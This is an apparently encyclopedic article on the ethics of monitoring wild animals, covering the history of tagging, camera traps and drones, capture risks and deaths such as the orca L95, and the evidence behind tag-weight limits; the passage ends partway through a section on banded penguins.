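# The ethics of monitoring wild animals with tags, camera traps and drones

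## What wildlife monitoring is and how it grew

Wildlife monitoring is the repeated observation of wild animals to find out where they go, how many there are, what they do and what kills them. For most of its history, people watched animals by eye and took notes. Biologists now do much of it with tags that animals carry, cameras that photograph whatever passes, and drones that film from above. Park managers, fisheries agencies, disease researchers and conservation groups all use the results. Monitoring raises an ethical question because the devices, or the work of installing them, can frighten, burden or injure the animals.

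### Tags, camera traps and drones

A tag is any device that an animal carries, such as a collar, harness, glued logger, dart or implant. Biologging means recording data with a tag, whether the tag stores the data or transmits them.

One of the better-known examples of wildlife monitoring is the tagging of seals in the Southern Ocean. Researchers catch a seal and glue a small box with an antenna to the fur on its head. The box measures the temperature, pressure and salinity of the water as the seal dives, and it transmits the readings through the Argos satellites each time the seal surfaces. It stays on until the seal's annual moult. According to the environmental news site Mongabay, an international consortium standardises the readings and passes them to oceanographic databases, including that of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Biologists use the data to learn where the seals feed,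 and oceanographers get measurements from waters around Antarctica that they know very little about.

A camera trap is an unattended camera that takes a burst of pictures when a warm body moves in front of it, so nobody has to catch the animal. Biologists can set out many of them in a pattern, called a camera grid, to estimate animals' numbers or movements across an area. Snapshot Serengeti, in Tanzania, has collected images since 2010. Colombia's Humboldt Institute runs a national network, Red Otus, on public and private land. In *Where wild things roam*, Birch and Morris (2026), who work at Google, put it at 446 cameras and more than 100,000 images in 2025. The institute's analysis suggests that some mammals are becoming more nocturnal, perhaps to avoid threats. Birch and Morris describe the network as part of the growth of Wildlife Insights, an online archive for camera-trap pictures.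 Anyone may browse the archive's public pages, but it blurs the exact locations of cameras, removes images of people and lets projects withhold their data under an embargo.

A drone is a small aircraft with no pilot on board. On the Okambara reserve in Namibia, where about 5% of the large animals carry GPS tags, armed researchers have posed as poachers while a drone filmed wildebeest, zebras and giraffes running from them. According to News Maven's *We will soon track poachers from space*, which relays a BBC report, the purpose was to train an algorithm to recognise how animals scatter from an armed human, so that it can alert guards. A drone leaves no equipment behind after its flight. In this case, the people on the ground frightened the animals, and they did so deliberately.

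Drones are also used to locate animals. Lahoz-Monfort and Magrath (2021), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Technologies for Species and Habitat Monitoring and Conservation*, show one that finds bridled nail-tail wallabies with a heat-sensitive camera and another that picks up signals from radio tags on orange-bellied parrots. With the second drone, nobody has to walk around with a hand-held antenna, but each parrot still carries a transmitter on its tail.

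### From leg rings to satellites

Systematic marking of wild birds began in 1899, when the Danish schoolteacher Hans Christian Mortensen started putting numbered aluminium rings on the legs of starlings. A ring is cheap and light, but researchers learn nothing from it until someone finds the bird again, and then they learn only one more place and date.

Radio let biologists follow an animal between those two points. Benson (2008), in *The Wired Wilderness*, traces part of the idea to the Soviet satellite that carried a live dog into orbit in 1957. Dwain Warner, an ornithologist at the University of Minnesota, noticed that the Russians were receiving readings from the dog's body, while no biologist could get them from an animal just outside the window. His colleague William Marshall began a radio study of ruffed grouse, a woodland game bird, in northern Minnesota in 1959. Marshall and the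 engineers who helped him designed the system so that researchers would hardly need to enter the forest. The system did not work as planned, and by the end of the project in 1965 the researchers were doing nearly all their tracking on foot.

Meanwhile in Illinois, the biologist Rexford Lord asked an engineer, William Cochran, whether he could build a radio collar for a cottontail rabbit. Cochran could, and the International Wolf Center (2017) dates the radio-tracking "revolution" from the paper the two men published in 1963. Cochran then moved to Minnesota and helped build an automatic station at Cedar Creek, where two towers picked up signals from collared animals every 45 seconds, day and night. The batteries were short-lived, and according to the University of Minnesota's *Laying the tracks for telemetry* (2023), staff had to recapture the animals several times a year to change the collars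 and keep the record continuous.

In Benson's account, the Minnesota biologists studied grouse to get firmer evidence for their arguments with hunters over regulations and habitat. They wanted a healthy grouse population for people to hunt and were not trying to save a species.

Opposition grew when biologists took the method into national parks. The twin brothers Frank and John Craighead began catching grizzly bears in Yellowstone in 1959, using traps and drugged darts. In 1960 they trapped 47 bears, three of which died from drug overdoses. They tattooed the other 44, took blood samples and dental impressions, clipped metal tags to their ears and threaded coloured streamers through slits in the ears or the scruff of the neck. They fitted the first two working radio collars in September 1961.

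Adolph Murie, a biologist in the National Park Service, had watched this with dismay. In 1962 the Service asked him about a plan to collar grizzlies in Alaska's Mount McKinley park, now Denali. He condemned it, and he kept up his opposition until he died in 1974. Tagging, he wrote in 1965, would "destroy the very essence of the poetry in wilderness". He also complained of "general manhandling", but in Benson's account his main objection was aesthetic and spiritual. To him, a grizzly in a radio collar was no longer the wild animal that the park existed to protect. Yellowstone's managers took up the same complaint at the end of the 1960s because the Craigheads were publicly attacking their decision to close the rubbish dumps where the bears fed. In the early 1970s the park's superintendent ordered rangers to start removing the brothers' tags.

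The Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave legal and financial weight to the claim that federal land agencies must prevent extinctions, and in 1975 the government listed Yellowstone's grizzlies as threatened. By then a joint federal and state team had resumed radio-tagging in the park. Mount McKinley approved a radio study of caribou in 1977. In the dispute over tagging, concern for the survival of species had prevailed over concern for wilderness. The law did not settle whether protecting a species also answers objections made on behalf of individual bears.

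Tagging was not adopted everywhere. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed to radio-tag bowhead whales off Arctic Alaska, using a harpoon or shotgun to attach the tags. Marine mammal scientists and Iñupiat whalers rejected the plan, and the researchers estimated the population from recordings of whale calls instead.

Satellite tags then let biologists track animals without staying within radio range. From 1989 biologists used them to follow albatrosses, which longline fishing boats were killing on the high seas. In the late 1990s David Anderson of Wake Forest University also sent daily reports of his birds' movements to tens of thousands of schoolchildren and other followers. In 2004 a British bookmaker took bets on a race between tagged albatrosses from Tasmania to South Africa. GPS receivers have since replaced radio location for many species, though *A Review of Miniature Radio Transmitters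 for Wildlife Tracking* notes that many others still need it. One Israeli system now locates bats as small as 7 grams by radio, usually within a minute.

Camera traps spread later. *Wildlife Insights*, a paper on the archive of the same name, describes their use growing exponentially over a decade as the hardware became smaller and cheaper. Pictures began to arrive faster than volunteers could sort them. In 2018 Norouzzadeh and colleagues showed that a neural network could identify 48 species in the Snapshot Serengeti pictures with over 93% accuracy, about as well as volunteers, as long as the test pictures resembled those it had trained on.

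SpeciesNet, a Google model that anyone can download for free, covers nearly 2,500 categories of animal. Birch and Morris report that it found 99.4% of the images that contained animals in test projects held back from its training. It gave a species name in 83% of cases, and 94.5% of those names were right, so it correctly named the species in about 78% of cases. A person still has to check the rest, but a researcher with a laptop can now process about 11 million Serengeti images in days.

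### The scale of monitoring in 2025 and 2026

No single register covers all the world's monitored animals, so the best figures come from archives. The largest for tags comes from Movebank, a database hosted by the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior in Germany. Movebank's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reported that the database held data on close to 300,000 animals and 9.3 billion recorded locations, or roughly 31,000 per animal. By August 2026, it held 11.6 billion locations from 10,143 studies.

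The count of locations depends heavily on how often tags report. One study of Egyptian fruit bats added more than 8 million locations in March 2026, according to Movebank's *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026). The count of animals excludes studies whose owners never deposited the data and includes animals from older projects that no longer carry a tag. Other tallies overlap with this one to an unknown degree. Motus, a network of automatic radio receivers for small animals, lists 50,932 tagged animals of 402 species. Rudd et al. (2026) counted more than 54,200 accelerometers (movement sensors) in studies published between 1961 and 2021, but 38% of those were on cows.

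The most ambitious plan to expand monitoring is ICARUS, a project to collect data from lightweight tags by satellite. Its first receiver worked on the International Space Station from 2020 to 2022 and stopped when Russia's war against Ukraine ended the cooperation it relied on. The Max Planck Society's *Icarus launches second system into orbit* describes the replacement, which began with a receiver on a shared satellite launched in November 2025. A dedicated satellite called Raven was to follow, and eventually six receivers would provide up to six updates a day from each animal. Partridge (2026) reported in *New satellite launched from space to save lives of cheetahs* that Raven reached orbit in May 2026.

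National Geographic's *Suivre les animaux depuis l'espace, le pari du projet ICARUS* reported that, as of mid-2026, delays had kept the team from exchanging data between the first satellite and any tag on an animal. About 3,000 tags, weighing 1 to 4 grams each, were ready to be fitted, and the team had ordered 3,000 more. The long-term aim is to follow 100,000 animals at once, a third of the number Movebank had accumulated in total.

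Wildlife Insights, a picture archive, holds about 200 million images with labels that people have verified. This total does not show how many animals were photographed, because one deer that feeds in front of a camera for an hour may account for dozens of pictures. Most animals in picture archives are also not individually identified.

### Welfare, the three Rs and the interests of a species

Animal welfare is how an animal's life goes for the animal itself: whether it is healthy, whether it is in pain or afraid, and whether it can feed, rest, move and breed as its kind does. Monitoring can lower welfare through the chase, the restraint, the drugs, the weight of the tag or the noise of an aircraft, even without leaving a visible injury. In *Privacy in the Wild*, the lawyer Christopher Wlach takes privacy to be an animal's interest in being let alone, as distinct from its freedom from physical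 harm or confinement.

Researchers have a practical reason to care about welfare. Steven Portugal, who uses tags to study animals at Royal Holloway in London, told Mongabay that an animal whose tag alters its behaviour produces useless data. But concern for good data protects the animal only where the harm would distort what the researcher wants to measure, and a tag that chafes may still record an accurate position.

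The usual rules for limiting harm are the three Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959 for laboratory animals. Replacement means answering the research question without using live animals or, in a looser sense common in fieldwork, without handling them. Reduction means using no more animals than the question requires. Refinement means changing the procedure so that each animal suffers less. The bowhead researchers who switched from harpooned tags to recorded calls practised replacement in the looser sense. A longer-lasting battery that spares a raccoon two recaptures is a refinement. Many legal systems have since written the three Rs into their rules for research.

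The three Rs can conflict. Fitting fewer animals with heavier, more capable tags, for example, increases the load on each one. Replacement also has limits. Forest Isbell, associate director of the Cedar Creek reserve, points out that camera traps cannot follow a particular animal's movements as radio tags can, though they provide other information about populations and species. A project can also satisfy all three Rs and still not be worth doing, because they don't address whether the study's question is worth answering.

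Welfare belongs to individual animals, since a species cannot be hungry or afraid. A species survives as long as enough of its members live and breed, so a study can harm some animals without threatening their species. The three grizzlies that died in 1960 were about 6% of those the Craigheads trapped that year, and a population can often absorb a loss of that size, particularly if the study leads to better protection. Rarity does not change what capture feels like to an animal. A common rabbit may be as frightened when handled as one of the last parrots of its kind, although conservationists have far more reason to handle the parrot.

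Tagging sometimes benefits the animal that carries the tag. In Great Meadows, a refuge outside Boston, field workers used radio tags to find female Blanding's turtles that had wandered close to busy roads and to fence off their nests. More often, tagging benefits others. After a study in which 53 wandering albatrosses carried radar detectors, the French navy tagged 250 albatrosses to locate illegal fishing vessels. Fishing gear is a leading human cause of death among seabirds, so albatrosses in general may well be safer as a result, but an individual bird benefits only if the authorities reach a boat that would have killed it.

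Seals tagged to measure Antarctic water are even less likely to benefit from their tags. Fabian Roquet, an oceanographer who helped to develop the tags, denies that the animals serve as instruments, because ecologists with biological questions always run the deployments and the ocean data are an extra. But the ecologists' interest in the seals does not show that any seal is better off. Rory Wilson, a biologist at Swansea University who has designed tags, holds that biologging must primarily help the animal that wears the device. "No animal likes being tagged," he said, and he thought a tag fitted to study glacial meltwater would be hard to justify to a seal.

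A wild animal cannot consent to being monitored as a human volunteer can consent to a medical trial, after hearing the risks and weighing them against the benefit to strangers. It can struggle or flee, and researchers plan for both, but it cannot refuse on the ground that the study serves others. The people who decide for it usually want the data. The ethical question is what, if anything, entitles them to impose the burden when most of the benefit goes to other animals, the species or humans.

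## Capture, handling and implanted devices

For most tagged animals, the burden begins with capture. Cooke, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Biologging and biotelemetry tools bridge behaviour and physiology*, make the case for tagging but acknowledge that an animal is not better off for carrying a device. It bears the handling, any surgery and the device. Large whales do not have to be caught, because a crew can fire or push a tag into them from a boat, but this method causes injuries of its own.

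### Pursuit, trapping and restraint

Biologists catch land mammals in box traps, foot snares and nets. They also chase them, sometimes by helicopter, and shoot them with drugged darts. An animal fighting a trap can break its teeth or a leg, and it can overheat or freeze if nobody comes soon enough. A dart can miss the muscle and pierce the chest or belly. Even after a good shot, the drug takes minutes to work, and meanwhile the half-drugged animal may fall or run into water and drown.

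Catching animals at sea for tagging can look much like hunting. *Using quantile regression and relative entropy* (Nielsen, Tervo and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team in East Greenland caught narwhals. The team stretched a net of 40 or 80 metres from the shore to an anchor, and when a whale appeared, they herded it into the net with speedboats. They freed the net from its anchor and pulled it to shore with the whale inside. Four to six people in survival suits held the whale in shallow water while others fitted the tags. Recorded handling times ranged from 18 to 90 minutes.

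In *Best practice guidelines for cetacean tagging* (2019), Andrews, Baird and colleagues recommend that captured whales and dolphins always be able to surface and breathe at will, because they can drown in a net. They also recommend that teams decide before setting out how long they will pursue an animal and how many times they will try to catch it, and that they avoid mothers with calves unless the research is about them. The guidelines are voluntary, and the paper describes them as standards to strive for.

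Drugs spare a land animal some of the fear and struggle of restraint, but they add risks. A sedated animal may breathe too weakly, choke on its stomach contents or lose control of its temperature. Vets can reverse some drugs with an antidote but have to wait for others to wear off, and recovery time varies between species. In *Evaluation of medetomidine-tiletamine-zolazepam as a partially reversible field anesthesia combination for mesocarnivores*, coyotes took significantly longer to recover than red foxes given the same mixture. Andrews and colleagues advise against general anaesthesia for whales and dolphins, because these animals breathe voluntarily and may stop breathing when fully unconscious.

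### Capture myopathy and capture deaths

An animal can also die from being chased, even if it escapes with no visible injuries. Capture myopathy is muscle damage caused by the stress and exertion of capture. During a long chase or struggle, the muscles use energy faster than the blood can supply oxygen. Lactic acid builds up, body temperature rises and muscle cells begin to break down. The dying cells leak potassium, which can stop the heart, and myoglobin, a muscle protein that can block and damage the kidneys.

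Capture myopathy can kill an animal within minutes or only after days or weeks. In slower cases the animal grows stiff and weak and passes dark urine, and a predator may well kill it first. Treatment seldom works, so teams try to prevent the condition by keeping chases short, avoiding hot weather, covering the animal's eyes and releasing it quickly. Deer, antelope and long-legged birds are among the most at risk.

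Some of the best figures for deaths from all capture causes come from Scandinavia. Arnemo and colleagues (2006), in *Risk of Capture-related Mortality in Large Free-ranging Mammals*, pooled records from long-running projects that immobilised animals with drugs.

| Species | Captures | Deaths due to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Moose | 2,816 | 0.7% |
| Brown bear | 1,079 | 0.9% |
| Wolverine | 461 | 2.8% |
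| Grey wolf | 89 | 3.4% |
| Eurasian lynx | 380 | 3.9% |

The wolf figure is based on only three deaths. Arnemo and colleagues thought a death rate above 2% was unacceptable for large mammals, but the rate was higher than that in three of their five species.

These are rates per capture, and many studies catch the same animal again to change a battery or remove a collar. If the risk stayed at 3.9% each time, a lynx caught three times would have about an 11% chance of dying from capture. The rates may be too low, because a team can easily miss a death a week later or attribute it to something else.

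### Attaching a tag or implanting one

The simplest attachments don't pierce the skin. A collar goes around the neck, glue holds a logger to fur, and suction cups hold one to a whale for a few hours or, at most, a few days. A collar stays on only if the neck is narrower than the head, so an otter can slip out of one. Harnesses chafe, catch on branches or fishing line, and add drag in water. Andrews and colleagues advise against using them on wild whales and dolphins.

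An implant avoids most of these problems. It has no external parts to snag or slow the animal, except perhaps an antenna, and it doesn't tighten as the animal grows, which makes implants attractive for young fish. But the animal has to undergo surgery to receive it.

To implant a tag in a fish, the surgeon usually adds an anaesthetic to the water and waits until the fish rolls over. The fish then lies belly-up in a trough with water running over its gills. The surgeon makes a short cut in the belly, slides the tag into the body cavity and closes the wound with a few stitches. Diving ducks and loons inhale an anaesthetic gas instead, and the antenna of a satellite transmitter comes out through the skin of the back. Vets also anaesthetise otters and other mammals, and place the device in the abdomen or under the skin.

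Pain relief is better established for birds and mammals than for fish. A vet can give a bird or mammal a painkiller that outlasts the anaesthetic. Fish often get only an anaesthetic bath, whose effects wear off soon after they return to clean water, and researchers know much less about which painkillers work in them. Andrews and colleagues recommend local anaesthetic "when time permits" for captured small toothed whales, especially if the tag needs several holes, but whales tagged with darts from a boat get no pain relief.

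Whale tags vary widely in how deeply they enter the body. Some sit outside it, held to the fin by one or more barbed darts. Others are bolted through the fin. The deepest kind, used on large whales, is a metal cylinder that sits mostly inside the body, sometimes reaching into the muscle beneath the blubber, with an antenna above the skin. The crew has to set the force of the shot to suit the whale's distance. If they shoot a near whale with the gun set for a far one, the tag hits much harder and can tear more tissue or go in too deep.

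Microbes can enter through any such wound. Crews used to disinfect whale tags, which kills most of the microbes on them, but Andrews and colleagues now ask for full sterilisation, which kills all of them, as with surgical implants for humans. In one common chemical solution, strong disinfection takes 45 minutes and sterilisation takes ten hours, so a crew can't sterilise a tag between two attempts to tag a whale. Some teams have coated tags with antibiotics, but it is unclear whether this prevents infection, and antibiotics don't work against fungi.

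The body also rejects implants. Fish may enclose a tag in scar tissue or expel it through the wound, the body wall or even the gut. A whale's tissues normally push a tag's anchors outwards until the tag drops off, usually within a few months, though some whales have kept pieces for years.

### Release and recovery

The largest comparison of behaviour after release is *Mammals show faster recovery from capture and tagging in human-disturbed landscapes* (Stiegler, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024), which covers 1,585 collared land mammals of 42 species. It compares each animal's movement and activity in the first ten days with its level on days 11 to 20, taken as normal. More than 70% of the species behaved differently at first. Herbivores travelled farther than usual, while carnivores and omnivores moved less. Most species returned to normal within four to seven days, and animals that lived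 near people recovered faster.

This design can measure only the part of the disturbance that wears off. If a collar made a deer less active for as long as she wore it, days 11 to 20 would be affected too, and the deer would seem to have recovered. A baseline that starts on day 11 may also be too early for some species. In *Settle Down! Ranging Behaviour Responses of Roe Deer*, which compared five capture methods at 14 sites, the deer took between ten days and a month to return to their average ranging, whichever method was used.

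A better test compares the same animal before and after capture. In *Stress responses to repeated captures in a wild ungulate*, researchers made this comparison for reindeer on Svalbard, some of which also had surgery. After the first capture, six of 23 animals were slow to return to their earlier activity, and the mean recovery time was 11 hours. After the second, 12 of 18 were slow, but the mean recovery time was about three hours. Sedation added an average of eight hours.

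The Greenland whales also recovered within hours. Nielsen and colleagues followed 20 narwhals with tags that recorded depth, and got usable acceleration data from 18 of them. Bursts of vigorous movement returned to normal in under three hours, and ordinary movement in roughly one to ten. Diving took longer, up to ten hours in narwhals handled for less than 58 minutes and up to 16 in those handled for longer. That is a good reason to work fast, though other differences between the groups may have affected the result. Six of the 13 whales handled for longer were female, compared with two of the other seven, and a whale that is harder to handle may also react more strongly.

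The same study included four bowhead whales, which a crew chased for 30 to 45 minutes and tagged with an eight-metre pole. Their movement settled within three hours and their diving within nine. But the tags stayed on for only 8 to 24 hours, which left little normal behaviour for comparison. For both species, the researchers assumed that the tag itself had no lasting effect.

Normal movement does not prove that the body has recovered. Two reported effects would not show in a week of GPS positions. *A role for lakes in revealing the nature of animal movement* (Lennox, Westrelin and colleagues, 2021) cites work on largemouth bass in which a single severe stress still had effects many months later, when oxygen in the water ran low. Stiegler and colleagues mention a study of Eurasian beavers in which dominant animals lost considerable weight with repeated captures.

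### Removal, and collars on growing animals

Tags should eventually come off. Recapturing an animal to remove its tag repeats the risks of capture but lets a vet examine the wound. In Florida's Sarasota Bay, researchers tagged ten bottlenose dolphins in May 2012, then recaptured eight that July and checked their health. The tags on the other two dropped off as planned. According to an International Whaling Commission workshop report (2020), earlier dolphin tags needed several pins through the fin and sometimes injured it, while the newer design needs only one pin.

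The alternative is to build in a part that releases the device, such as a cotton insert that rots or an electronic catch that opens on a set date or at a radio command. The Greenland bowheads carried a magnesium link that corroded in seawater. How quickly these materials rot or corrode depends on the weather or the water, and an electronic catch needs a working battery. Barrett, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of a failed error culture in biologging*, say that release mechanisms sometimes open at the wrong time or never open, and that animals have become trapped in their own attachments. Researchers mostly share these stories by word of mouth. An animal whose collar opens early has gone through capture for little data, and it may wear a dead collar for life if the release never opens.

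A collar that stays the same size is dangerous for a young animal. As the neck grows, the band presses into the skin, then cuts it, and the wound can become infected. If the animal keeps growing, the collar can make it hard to swallow or breathe. Biologists therefore use collars that expand, often with folds held by weak stitching.

In 2013 a University of Zurich team studying how lynx affect roe deer put such collars on fawns in the canton of Bern. The thread was supposed to dissolve as the fawns grew. In mid-August the team found that many collars had not widened, and gamekeepers shot the fawns wearing them. Swissinfo's *Deer study goes awry* reported that they shot 18 of the 46 fawns collared that year. The Local reported that 24 collars were faulty, and that two of the fawns wearing them had died of unknown causes and hunters had killed the rest. Six other collars from the same batch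 had opened properly, so a test on a few of them could have missed the fault.

Adult male deer can also outgrow a collar, because their necks swell in the breeding season. In Delaware, the Cape Gazette reported neck wounds on three of 14 mature bucks wearing GPS collars. Researchers collared 85 deer in and around Bloomington, Indiana, in 2016. A resident later found one of the bucks dead with an open wound near its throat, and told Indiana Public Media that a conservation officer had blamed the collar.

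### The death of killer whale L95

Parts of a tag can stay in an animal after the tag comes off. On 23 February 2016, scientists from the US agency NOAA went out to tag killer whales off the coast of Washington state, to learn where the endangered southern resident population went in winter and how it found food. The tag was about the size of a 9-volt battery (Associated Press, 2016) and had two titanium darts a little over five centimetres long. Small backward-facing petals on the darts held it in the fin.

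The crew's first shot missed and the tag landed in the sea. They retrieved it, cleaned it with alcohol and fired again, hitting L95, a 20-year-old male who looked healthy. The tag went in low on the dorsal fin, near the rear edge. Two days later he looked thin, with the outline of his ribs showing. The tag sent its last signal on 26 February. Observers saw him alive the next day, and the tag had apparently come off. On 30 March he was found dead off Vancouver Island.

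The pathologist Stephen Raverty examined the decomposing body on 1 April. Pieces of the darts were still in the fin. He found fungus invading the blood vessels around the tag wounds, and similar fungus in the lungs. He concluded that L95 had died of mucormycosis, a fungal infection that usually takes hold in damaged tissue or a weakened body, and that the infection had probably spread from the skin. He could not identify the species of fungus, or tell whether it came in on the tag or was already living on the whale's skin.

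NOAA then asked five outside specialists to review the case. Orca Conservancy's *NOAA* (2016) reproduces the summary of their comments. The panel agreed that the evidence was enough to implicate the tag site as a source of infection, and that this infection had most likely contributed to the whale's death. They disagreed on whether it had spread from the fin to the lungs or from the lungs to the fin, or whether L95 had two separate infections. They also suspected that his immune system was already weak. Two days is very little time for a healthy whale to become visibly thin, so he may have been in poor condition when the crew tagged him.

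The panel listed several things that could have made the infection more likely. Seawater had contaminated the tag, and alcohol had not fully disinfected it. Microbes could have grown on the broken petals left in the wound. The tag was also close to large blood vessels, which could have helped the fungus spread.

Seven other killer whales had carried similar tags without dying from them, and NOAA knew of no deaths among more than 500 tagged whales and dolphins. That is some reassurance, but most whales that die at sea are never found, and L95 could easily have been one of them. A study in Hawaii found no significant difference in survival between tagged and untagged whales of two species, but according to the International Whaling Commission, it had little power to detect one. The workshop's other evidence suggests that a clean wound usually heals within a year, with little scarring. Researchers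 saw that darts or tags had broken in a small share of cases, and the pieces left in those whales caused chronic inflammation.

The Center for Whale Research's *L95 died from fungal infection* (2016) noted that these whales routinely survive superficial skin wounds, and suggested that L95 was perhaps just unlucky to get an improperly sterilised tag. NOAA had halted the tagging in April. KNKX's *NOAA Says Tagging, Fungal Infection Contributed To Orca's Death* reported that NOAA suspended the programme indefinitely after the panel's findings came out in October.

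The panel recommended that crews not use an implantable tag that had touched seawater until a laboratory had re-sterilised it. For species that are not endangered, in places far from a laboratory, it would accept soaking the tag for 10 to 20 minutes in a disinfectant that kills fungi. Andrews and colleagues, including Raverty, went further in 2019 and made re-sterilisation the standard for any tag that misses and lands in the sea.

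Breakage is harder to solve. Researchers tagging blue, fin and humpback whales switched from titanium darts to stainless steel and saw far fewer break, perhaps none. But steel is less inert than titanium, so a piece left in the whale may do more harm. Some panel members doubted that anyone should keep implanting tags in the southern residents. They wrote that if the whales were already underfed and in poor health, it might be wiser to measure their condition from photographs.

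## The load of a carried tag

An animal that comes through capture unhurt still has to carry the tag, sometimes for years. Biologists usually judge whether the load is acceptable by its weight. Under the 3% rule, a tag should weigh no more than 3% of the animal's body mass, so a 500-gram crow may carry 15 grams and a 50-kilogram cheetah 1.5 kilograms. A field team needs only scales to apply the rule, and a committee can check it from a form, but little evidence supports it.

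### Where the 3% rule came from

*Animal lifestyle affects acceptable mass limits for attached tags* (Wilson, Rose and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea that a tag should weigh less than 5% of an animal's body mass to a 1969 publication by R. B. Brander and William Cochran, the engineer who had built the rabbit collar. Early observers had noticed that tags below this limit apparently caused no change in behaviour. Researchers later tested the 5% figure on bats, and some authors prefer 3%. *Great tits do not compensate over time for a radio-tag-induced reduction* (Tomotani, Muijres and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the 5% limit for songbirds has no basis in scientific data. *The impact of bio-logging on body weight change of the Eurasian beaver* (Robstad, Lodberg-Holm and colleagues, 2021) reports recommended limits ranging from 0.7% to 10%, depending on species and author.

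Tags weighing well under 3% of an animal's body mass have done harm. In Panama, researchers fitted female howler monkeys with thin ball-chain collars weighing 1.2% of their body mass. The collars cut into 31% of the animals, in places through to the muscle. A wider collar might have hurt them less, even if it weighed more, because it would have spread the force over more skin. Payne, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a minimum reporting standard to promote animal welfare and data quality in biologging research*, describe a comparison of 1.2-kilogram and 1.8-kilogram GPS collars on zebras. Both weighed far less than 3% of a zebra's mass, yet while feeding, zebras in the heavier collar walked less than half as fast as those in the lighter one.

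A limit set as a percentage of body mass can also mislead a team about which animal to tag. It allows a heavier tag on a bird that has put on fat for migration than on a lean bird of the same size. But the fatter bird's wings are no bigger, and Tomotani and colleagues point out that it may already be struggling to fly well. Smaller electronics have reduced the load less than one might expect, because researchers have used them to tag smaller species, often still at 3% to 5% of body mass.

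### Force on a running animal

Weighing a tag gives the load on an animal that is standing still. When the animal runs, its body speeds up and slows down with every stride, and the tag has to change speed with it. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the load grows with the acceleration. As a share of the animal's own weight, it is:

**load ÷ body weight = (tag mass ÷ body mass) × (acceleration ÷ g)**

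Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. When the animal is at rest, the second bracket equals 1, so a tag with 3% of the animal's mass adds a load of 3% of its body weight. Wilson and colleagues put collars containing movement sensors on ten species of wild mammal, from koalas to lions. The table applies their cheetah readings to a 50-kilogram animal wearing a 1.5-kilogram collar.

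| Activity | Acceleration of the collar | Load as a share of body weight | Equivalent mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1 g | 3% | 1.5 kg |
| Walking, average peak per stride | 1.37 g | 4.1% | 2.1 kg |
| Bounding, average peak per stride | 6.25 g | 19% | 9.4 kg |
| Highest peak recorded | 18.1 g | 54% | 27 kg |

The 54% figure was a momentary peak from one cheetah of about 41 kilograms. Its real collar weighed less than 3% of its body mass, and the researchers only assumed that it was chasing prey at the time. Wilson and colleagues write that a 30-kilogram cheetah in a 3% collar could feel up to 16 extra kilograms during every bound of a chase, but by their own averages a typical bound would add about 5.6 kilograms, which is still six times the collar's weight.

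Part of the force comes from the way a collar hangs. A logger taped to a bird's back or glued to a seal's fur moves with the body, but a loose collar is thrown upwards, falls freely for a moment and then hits the neck. When Wilson's team had 12 pet and shelter dogs run in weighted collars, peak force rose faster with speed in the heavier collars, which swung more. Doubling a collar's mass can therefore more than double the force. A closer fit, padding and a wider band should all help.

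The team proposes correcting the 3% rule for each species. A researcher would record the acceleration of a few animals over days or weeks, find the value in g they stay below for 95% of their active time, and divide 3% by that value. For the ten species, this gave limits from 1.6% to 2.98%. Koalas, whose readings stay close to 1 g, need almost no correction, but pine martens, which move by bounding, need a large one.

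The choice of 95% is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and it suits some animals badly. A cheetah spends so little time sprinting that even a 99% threshold leaves out the sprints in which it catches its food. To keep the load under 3% at the 18.1 g peak, a 50-kilogram cheetah's collar could weigh only about 83 grams.

Nobody has shown how much damage a given force does. The dogs chose the same speeds whatever their collars weighed. Wilson and colleagues didn't test whether collared cheetahs catch less prey, though they note that cheetahs probably depend heavily on how often their hunts succeed. Their calculation shows that two animals carrying tags that weigh 3% of their body mass can experience very different forces, but it doesn't give a safe level for either animal.

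### Drag in water and air

On land, the air hardly slows an animal down. In water or in flight, it also has to push the tag through whatever it is moving in. The extra power this takes is:

**power = ½ × density × drag coefficient × frontal area × speed³**

The drag coefficient describes how streamlined the tag is, and the frontal area is how much of it faces the flow. Drag does not depend on the tag's mass, so a swimmer can need more power to pull a light tag with a blunt front than a heavier, smoother one. The power needed rises with the cube of speed, so an animal that doubles its speed needs eight times the power to pull the same tag. Drag also increases with the density of the fluid, and water is about 800 times as dense as air.

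Some tagged swimming animals save energy by slowing down, so they cover less distance in a day. A tag's weight matters less to them than to running animals, because water supports a tag that neither sinks nor floats. But northern elephant seals carrying experimental floats and weights had to change how often they stroked to keep up their speed.

Flying animals have to overcome both drag and weight. To climb, a bird must push air downwards, and it can do so only over the area its wings sweep. Tomotani and colleagues treat that area as a disk whose diameter is the wingspan *b*, so each unit of area supports a load of 4*W* ÷ π*b*², where *W* is the bird's weight. Because the wingspan stays the same, a tag weighing 6% of the bird raises this load by 6%.

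Researchers tested how carrying a tag affects flight in 18 wild-caught great tits. They randomly gave each bird no tag, a tag weighing about 6% of its body mass or one weighing about 7.5%, and filmed the birds flying up a vertical tunnel towards a light. The tagged birds climbed more slowly. Over the next four weeks all the birds got faster, apparently with practice, but the tagged ones improved less and were still slower on day 28. They also did not lose weight to offset the tag.

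Each group had only six birds, and both tags were above the usual limits. But the experiment detected a slower climb, which fieldwork could easily miss. Earlier studies had used the same two tag models on wild great tits and found no effect on breeding. This may be because a slower climb matters only when a hawk attacks, or because tagged birds take fewer risks.

How a tag is attached also matters. According to Payne and colleagues, backpack harnesses alter flight more than loops around the legs, probably because they add more drag. Mitchell, Dick and colleagues (2025) found no effect of a leg-loop transmitter on the energy a small migratory songbird used in flight. Tags can also cause harm unrelated to weight or drag. Bald ibises with transmitters on their upper backs developed cloudy corneas because they roosted with their heads close to the device and its radiation. Moving the transmitter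 slightly solved the problem.

### Ten years of banded penguins

The best long experiment on drag used flipper bands, which are metal rings around the base of a penguin's flipper. Each band has a number that biologists can read from a distance, so they don't have to catch the bird again. But penguins swim with their flippers alone, and *Reliability of flipper-banded penguins as indicators of climate change* (Saraux, Le Bohec and colleagues, 2011) cites a study in which bands made captive Adélie penguins use 24% more energy to swim.

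Biologists had known since the 1970s that bands could injure penguins' flippers, especially during the moult, and many programmes stopped using them in the late 1980s. Others continued because some one-year studies had found no harm and researchers assumed that a penguin got used to its band within a year.

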